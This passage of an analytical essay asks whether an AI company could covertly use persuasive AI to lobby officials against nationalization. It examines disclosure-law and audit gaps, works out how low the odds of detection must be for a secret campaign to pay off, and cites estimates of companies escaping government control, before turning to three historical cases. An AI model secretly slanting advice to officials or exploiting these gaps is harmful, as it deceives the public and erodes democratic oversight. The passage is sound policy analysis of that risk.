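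European rules come closer to the case of a threatened company. All three companies have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires them to assess harmful manipulation as one of four specified risks. The code's definition includes strategically distorting beliefs by targeting large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers", a phrase that fits the two hundred officials in the opening scenario. But the underlying law mainly covers models that a company puts on the European market, so it might never apply to a model that a company used only for its own lobbying in Washington.

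#### Staff

Employees could object to their company using AI to persuade officials, or tell someone about it. A venture capitalist writing for Brookings argues that the people who build AI hold more power than their chief executives, and notes that these workers have protested against military contracts, written open letters and asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate their own company. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have joined public campaigns to influence policy.

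The same employees may dislike a takeover even more than the lobbying. Someone who objects to military contracts is unlikely to want the army as an employer, and might volunteer to help with the lobbying. Worry also doesn't reliably lead to action. According to Fortune (2026), a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September said publicly that more senior employees are more concerned, but that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

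An AI-run campaign would also need fewer people to go along with it. Davidson and colleagues warn that leaders could replace staff with an AI workforce loyal only to them, which removes the people who might have refused. A dozen executives could run a campaign that once took two hundred lobbyists. But more than two dozen people talked to Mills about some of the most sensitive matters inside two AI companies, so executives can't count on secrecy. The law gives such people patchy protection. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, which it defines by deaths, injuries and property damage. Secretly slanted advice to a minister would be hard to fit into that definition.

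#### Disclosure law and auditors

American lobbying disclosures would show that a campaign existed, but not much about its content. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company with its own lobbyists reports every quarter how much it spent, which issues it lobbied on, and which agencies and houses of Congress it contacted. It doesn't have to name the officials or disclose what it told them. In the opening scenario, the six weeks could be over before the report was due.

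The Act also defines a lobbyist as an individual who makes more than one lobbying contact for a client and spends at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying. An AI system is not an individual, but a company that also employed a human lobbyist would probably still have to report the contacts its AI made. The Act's exemption for written answers to an official's specific questions matters more, because such answers are nearly all that a chatbot produces when officials question it. It also matters more that the Act doesn't cover contacts with most career civil servants, including many who would draft a takeover plan. Britain's register is narrower still, since it applies to consultants who lobby for clients and leaves out a company's own staff.

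Outside auditors could ask to see what the company's models had been doing. AI companies made a "morally binding" commitment to internal controls in the accord they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, objects that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, but the minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until a month later. An auditor who answers to the board would find it hard to expose a campaign that the board approved, and nothing in these sources suggests that auditors will look at lobbying.

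### Whether exposure would bring a takeover forward

A company might hold back because getting caught would be worse than not trying. Many officials who support a takeover would do so because they fear that the company has become too powerful to leave alone. Discovering a secret AI campaign to change their minds would confirm that fear, and undecided officials would learn that the company had tried to sway them too. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that Washington is already losing patience with AI leaders, whom lawmakers increasingly see as a political liability.

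With some invented figures, we can see how low the risk of discovery would have to be. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 40% without a campaign, 30% with a campaign that stays secret, and 70% if somebody exposes it. If d is the chance of exposure, the campaign leaves the company better off only when

30(1 − d) + 70d < 40,

which means that d must be below 25%. With two hundred targets, each acting independently, the chance that at least one official notices and reports the campaign is 1 − (1 − q)²⁰⁰, where q is the chance for each. That stays below 25% only if q is less than about one in 700. A company that approached five officials could tolerate a q of more than one in 20.

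One objection is that lobbying hardly ever provokes a takeover. Large companies routinely lobby against unwelcome laws, and officials expect it. Even the broadband industry's millions of fake comments on net neutrality ended in fines and embarrassment, with the industry's preferred rule in place. A company that signs its briefs has no hidden lobbying to expose. This objection seems right about open lobbying, and it gives the company a good reason to stay honest. It is less convincing about hidden AI influence, because governments don't take over broadband companies for being too persuasive, but an AI company that secretly uses AI to influence officials is exercising the kind of power they worry about.

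Even an open campaign could do some damage in this way if it worked too visibly. If a dozen sceptical legislators changed their minds within a week of talking to the company's chatbot, their colleagues, especially those who had opposed the company all along, might well ask what else it could talk people into.

### How likely a company is to get past its government

In November 2026, the research organisation Forethought published an estimate of the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a repost from Forethought's newsletter, puts it at about 23%. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%. The paper gives this low figure mainly because officials in the company's own government could notice its growing power and step in.

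Both figures are conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and on AI systems reliably doing what the people controlling them intend. If there is a 50% chance that both conditions hold, and no danger of this kind otherwise, the figure for the company routes falls from 8% to 4%. The author describes the figures as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model built on more detailed gut estimates, and gives wide ranges around them. They are useful for seeing how one person who has thought about the problem weighs the routes against one another, but the 8% is not based on any experiment or count of past cases.

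Taking control of the future is also far harder than staying private, so a company could have a good chance of defeating a nationalization bill but almost no chance of ruling the world. And the reasoning behind the 8% partly assumes what premise 6 disputes. A government can stop a company only if its officials see the danger and agree to act, and a persuasive AI would be trying to influence those same officials. If they relied on the company's model to judge how powerful the company had become, the government might not use its means of stopping it.

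The head of government matters more in the estimate than the company does, since he is involved in most of the 23%. The two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and the head of a democratic government teaming up with a leading AI company. In the second, the company would not need to talk him out of nationalizing it, and officials who wanted nationalization would have to persuade him.

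## Three companies that argued against government control

Companies argued against government control long before AI could help them. In 1858 the East India Company had the philosopher John Stuart Mill write its case to the British Parliament. In 1949 the sugar refiner Tate & Lyle took its case to British shoppers, and in 2026 Anthropic fought the US Department of War over limits on the military use of its models. All three had skilled advocates and easily got a hearing, so their experience is a reasonable test of how much good arguments can help a company that already has an audience.

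### The East India Company

The East India Company started as a trading firm, conquered much of India, and gave up the last of its trade in 1833. By the 1850s its directors in London governed British India together with a minister, the President of the Board of Control, who could change the instructions they drafted for India. Parliament renewed this arrangement in 1853, but for no fixed term, and on the basis that the Company held India in trust for the Crown. The government could therefore end the Company's rule with an ordinary act of Parliament.

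In May 1857 soldiers in the Company's Bengal army mutinied, and a rebellion spread across much of northern India. By the end of the year the directors knew that the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, was preparing a bill to end their rule. When they asked for details, he declined to give any until he presented the bill. Mill, who had worked for the Company since 1823 and now ran the office that drafted its instructions, had to write its defence without having seen the plan.

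Mill began with the Company's record, writing that it had won an empire at its own expense while governments answerable to Parliament were losing another in America, and that India had never cost the British treasury anything. He then argued that ministers already had the deciding voice on India, so if its government had failed, they were at least as responsible as the directors. He thought it would be unreasonable to abolish the directors' role, since they could not be mainly at fault, and give all the power to ministers, who had shared in every mistake. He asked Parliament to hold an inquiry before it changed anything.

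Mill also thought the timing was dangerous. Many people in Britain were complaining that the Company had been too considerate towards Indians and their religions. He warned that if Parliament abolished the Company while large numbers of British troops were arriving in India, Indians would expect the new government to attack their customs, and this fear could cause a general rising.

In the rest of the petition, Mill set conditions for any replacement. He argued that a minister who knew little about India would need a council of people who knew a lot, and that a council that couldn't check him would only be "a screen" for his decisions. The council should have at least as many members as the existing board of 18, a majority whom the minister had not appointed, and the right to draft the instructions itself. Mill pointed out that the Company's directors met these conditions about as well as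 anyone could, and asked Parliament to keep them if it could find nothing better.

Thomas Baring, who had chaired the last parliamentary committee on India, presented the Company's petition to the House of Commons. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he told the House that the directors had picked him to avoid any suspicion of party motives, and Earl Grey told the House of Lords that he doubted he had ever read "a more able State paper" than the petition.

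In his speech introducing the bill (Hansard, 12 February), Palmerston avoided most of Mill's arguments. He said he was not accusing the Company of any misconduct, which made its defence of its record largely irrelevant. He complained that Parliament held ministers responsible for India although they did not fully control it. Instructions went back and forth between two offices at opposite ends of London, and shareholders who might know nothing about India elected the directors. He answered the warning about a rising by predicting that Indian princes would respect the Queen far more than a company of merchants, so the change would be worth a large reinforcement of troops.

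Mill's best argument may even have helped Palmerston. If ministers already had the final say on everything important, an MP could conclude that they deserved most of the blame for the rebellion, or that the country could easily do without the directors.

Baring proposed that Parliament postpone any legislation. On 18 February, according to The Spectator, the Commons instead voted 318 to 173 to let Palmerston bring in his bill. To reverse that result, the Company would have had to win over 73 of Palmerston's 318 supporters, or about 23%. The most persuasive chatbot that Chen and colleagues tested raised the share of people on its side by about 19 percentage points, among participants who faced no pressure from party whips.

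The next day Palmerston lost a vote on an unrelated bill, about conspiracies to murder people abroad, and resigned. Nearly all the Conservatives who replaced him had supported Baring's call for delay. A threatened AI company could hardly hope for a better change of government, yet the new ministers brought in their own bill to end the Company's rule. Benjamin Disraeli, who led for the government in the Commons, said in April that they could not avoid acting after such a large majority. In the same speech, recorded in Hansard, he praised the "extraordinary exhibition of intellectual power" by the Company's officers.

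The best evidence of how much the arguments mattered comes from five years earlier. Mill had defended the Company before a Lords committee in 1852 with several of the same arguments, and in 1853 Parliament renewed the Company's powers, though it reduced the number of directors and gave the Crown a say in choosing some of them. The Company argued its case about as well in 1858. The main difference was the rebellion, after which leaving things alone no longer seemed the safe choice. The comparison is imperfect because the 1853 law had already weakened the Company, and some MPs had wanted to go further even then.

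In April, Mill stopped trying to save the Company and began working on the design of the council that would advise the new minister. He wrote five anonymous pamphlets and several official papers, and the Company's supporters in Parliament pressed for amendments. The final law was noticeably closer to his petition than Palmerston's bill had been.

| Feature of the council | Palmerston's bill | Mill's petition | Act of August 1858 |
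|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 8 | At least 18 | 15 |
| Who chose them | The Crown | Mostly someone other than the minister | The Crown chose 8, the outgoing directors 7 |
| Instructions to India | Minister had the last word | Council drafted them, minister decided | Minister showed them to the council first, unless secret or urgent |
| Extra spending from Indian revenue | Needed four members' agreement | Not covered | All such spending needed a majority of those present |

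Mill told a friend that the Company had won "nearly all the principles which we contended for". That overstated its success, because the minister could overrule the council on most subjects and Palmerston's bill had already included a check on some spending. Many MPs also had their own reason to want an independent council, since they disliked letting the Crown make so many appointments. The Company's arguments seem to have worked best where they offered MPs a practical solution to an existing worry.

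In July the Earl of Shaftesbury presented the Company's last petition to the Lords. According to Hansard, he told them that he disagreed with it but felt that such an important body should be able to put its final appeal on record.

### Tate & Lyle and Mr Cube

In 1949 the Labour government, which had already nationalized coal, railways and electricity, announced that it would take over sugar refining if it won the next election. Tate & Lyle, which dominated the industry, had little hope of changing ministers' minds, because their party had publicly committed to the plan and had a large majority in Parliament. But the plan depended on Labour winning the election, so the company could appeal to voters.

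Lord Lyle, who led the campaign, was a former Conservative MP, according to the New Statesman. The economic historian Philippe Chalmin writes that Aims of Industry, a group that campaigned for private enterprise, provided public relations specialists from the start.

The campaign's mascot, a cartoon sugar lump called Mr Cube, first appeared in July 1949. *Tate & Lyle's Mr. Cube* (2013), a post on an animation history blog, quotes the historian David Kynaston on how hard Mr Cube was to avoid. He was on sugar packets, delivery trucks and the ration-book holders that the company gave to housewives. There was also an animated film, *From Cane to Cube*.

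TIME reported that the company printed slogans such as "Tate, Not State" on the two million cartons it sold each day. At six days a week, four months of sales would have put about 200 million slogans into British homes, or about four per person. One carton warned that nationalization would make a hole in the shopper's pocket. Lord Lyle accused the Ministry of Food of trying to stop the campaign. The ministry replied that it had no power to intervene, though it controlled the sugar supply.

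Tate & Lyle didn't face the usual struggle for attention because its message came on a product people bought every week. The closest equivalent for an AI company would be its own chatbot. But a slogan on a carton is much less persuasive than a conversation, and even a chatbot that covertly argued with its users barely changed their views in the eight-week experiment.

The campaign was also cheap for its size, because the company already owned the cartons and the trucks. Hansard (1951) records a parliamentary question about the campaign's tax treatment. Tax commissioners had ruled that the spending was wholly for trade purposes, so the company could deduct it from taxable profits, and the tax authorities were appealing. In 1954 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, decided in the company's favour. The standard rate of income tax was 45% during the campaign, so the deduction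 saved the company at least £45 on every £100 it spent.

Labour won the election of February 1950, but its majority fell from 146 seats to five. The government did not introduce a bill to nationalize sugar. In March 1951 Lord Lyle told Tate & Lyle's shareholders that the company, with Mr Cube's help, could fairly claim to have won the first round. The Conservatives returned to power that October, and the company stayed private.

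Historians disagree about how much credit the campaign deserves. Noon, in *Goodbye, Mr Cube*, calls the character a symbol of political embarrassment and electoral setback for Labour, which is a weaker claim than calling him the cause of the setback. The political theorist Ralph Miliband gave more weight to business propaganda, including the campaigns by steelmakers and insurance companies. Other accounts emphasize changes to constituency boundaries, a tired government, the collapse of the Liberal vote, and the Conservatives' own attacks on rationing and controls.

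The 1951 election result makes it hard to believe that Mr Cube turned the country against nationalization. Labour won over 200,000 more votes than the Conservatives and their allies, but lost because its votes were badly distributed between constituencies. The Liberals also put up only 109 candidates, down from 475 the year before, and many of their former voters seem to have voted Conservative.

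Comparing sugar with steel helps explain why sugar escaped nationalization. The steel companies also campaigned against it, but Parliament had already passed the law to take them over in 1949, and the government went ahead in February 1951 despite its tiny majority. Nationalizing sugar would have needed a new bill, and some of Labour's leaders, including Herbert Morrison, had for some time preferred to consolidate the industries they had already taken over. The sugar campaign probably helped by discouraging ministers in a weak government from starting another fight, which it could do without persuading them that they were wrong.

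Nobody can measure how many votes the campaign changed, because that would require a comparison group that never saw the slogans, and nearly every household in Britain bought sugar.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic's model, Claude, was already in classified government systems when the company's dispute with the Department of War began. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but kept contractual bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events using an appeals court's opinion. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept this by 27 February.

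Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to impose these terms. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes Fortune calling the threat "a sort of soft nationalization". Anthropic's owners would have kept the company, but the government would have decided what the armed forces could do with its model. No legislature had to approve this, so for those three days the company mainly had to persuade Hegseth or the president.

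Amodei refused on 26 February. In a public statement, he argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. He also said the government's threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. The department maintained that the law, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces used their tools. The Cairo Review describes the conflict as being over who could set the limits, a question that evidence about the reliability of AI weapons could not have settled.

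President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Claude's removal as soon as practical and within 180 days, by 2 September. The government more typically uses this label for companies with suspected ties to hostile states, according to Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*.

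Anthropic took its case to court, with some success. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation was not based on a credible threat and was retaliation for the company's public criticism, as Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), she found that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but the government couldn't punish Anthropic by ordering other agencies to cut ties or by telling military contractors not to do unrelated business with it. Lin permanently blocked the measures the company had challenged in her court.

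On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled the other way on a related question. By two votes to one, it upheld the department's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain under a 2018 law on procurement security. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the department's systems, whether the department or a contractor used it, created a risk that the law covered. The court accepted the department's central point that it did not have to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations (Eastman, 2026, *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*).

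The second ruling also affected Anthropic's other customers. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advise military contractors to consider whether to stop using its products entirely. The D.C. Circuit's ruling kept Claude out of the department's supply chain, while Lin's ruling gave the company some protection against a wider boycott. In December 2026 Anthropic was still privately owned.

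The company's arguments explain only part of this outcome. They did not persuade Hegseth, although Amodei met him in person. The courts partly sided with the company, but judges decide only what the law allows, and even Lin accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude. The most likely reason the government didn't force Anthropic to supply its model is that it could buy one elsewhere. OpenAI announced its deal for classified networks on 27 February, within hours of Trump's order to federal agencies and days before Hegseth's formal determination. If the armed forces had depended on Claude as heavily as they depend on the company in the opening scenario, the government would have found it much harder to stop using Claude and more tempting to take control of Anthropic.

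There are signs that being useful helped Anthropic more than arguing did. In early June, while the department's removal order was in force, reports suggested that the National Security Agency, part of the department, was using Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. This didn't necessarily break the order, because the 180-day limit had not yet expired, but it suggests that at least some officials still wanted the model.

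Anthropic's public arguments may also have hurt it. If Lin was right, the company brought on the designation by criticizing the government's position. The Cairo Review argues separately that when Anthropic publicly warned that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, it conceded the main premise behind state control, that some AI systems are too important to treat as ordinary products. An official could fully agree with those warnings and conclude that the government should be in charge.

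The company attracted allies, but none of them could change the decision. About 100 OpenAI employees and 856 Google employees signed an open letter urging their employers to refuse to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight.

A better negotiator, one who understood exactly what Hegseth needed, might have found wording he could accept. Slashdot quotes Phillip Torrone, the managing director of an electronics company, who said the Pentagon offered OpenAI a contract "with the same red lines, just worded differently". If that is right, Anthropic and the Pentagon were closer than they seemed. Binder expects a very capable AI to find openings like this. But Torrone was commenting from outside, and similar words in two contracts can leave the government with quite different powers. Hegseth might also have wanted to make an example of Anthropic,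 in which case no wording would have satisfied him.

None of these accounts of the dispute mentions anyone using AI to persuade officials. Anthropic's staff may well have used Claude to help draft statements or legal papers, but that would be ordinary office work. The company's dispute with the department is therefore evidence only about conventional advocacy by executives and lawyers, even though Anthropic makes some of the world's most capable AI.

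### What these cases can and cannot show

Only Tate & Lyle faced nationalization in the strict sense. The East India Company stood to lose its power to govern, and Anthropic was arguing about its customers' use of a product. The three cases are too different to calculate a success rate from, and it isn't clear whether Anthropic succeeded. It kept its independence and its two limits, but lost a major customer and did not change the policy it objected to.

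All three arguments also became public. If a company privately persuaded a minister to drop a takeover plan, historians might never learn of the plan. Public fights are more likely after private persuasion has failed, so famous disputes probably make companies look less persuasive than they are. But these three companies may have argued better than most, since few can call on a writer like John Stuart Mill or print a slogan on sugar packets sold across the country.

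The East India Company's defeat shows that an argument can reach everyone with a say in the decision, impress its opponents and still lose. Tate & Lyle's survival shows that a company can stay private without convincing the ministers who wanted to nationalize it. It does not show that the Mr Cube campaign saved the company, because no one can know how the 1950 election would have turned out without it.

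The cases also don't show what a much better persuader would have achieved. People who think persuasion levels off can argue that Mill was already near the limit of what argument can do, so a cleverer petition would have failed too. People who expect superhuman persuasion can reply that he sent one document to hundreds of politicians and couldn't tailor it to each one. An AI could have talked separately with each of the 318 MPs who voted with Palmerston, learned what each wanted, and concentrated on winning over the 73 it needed.
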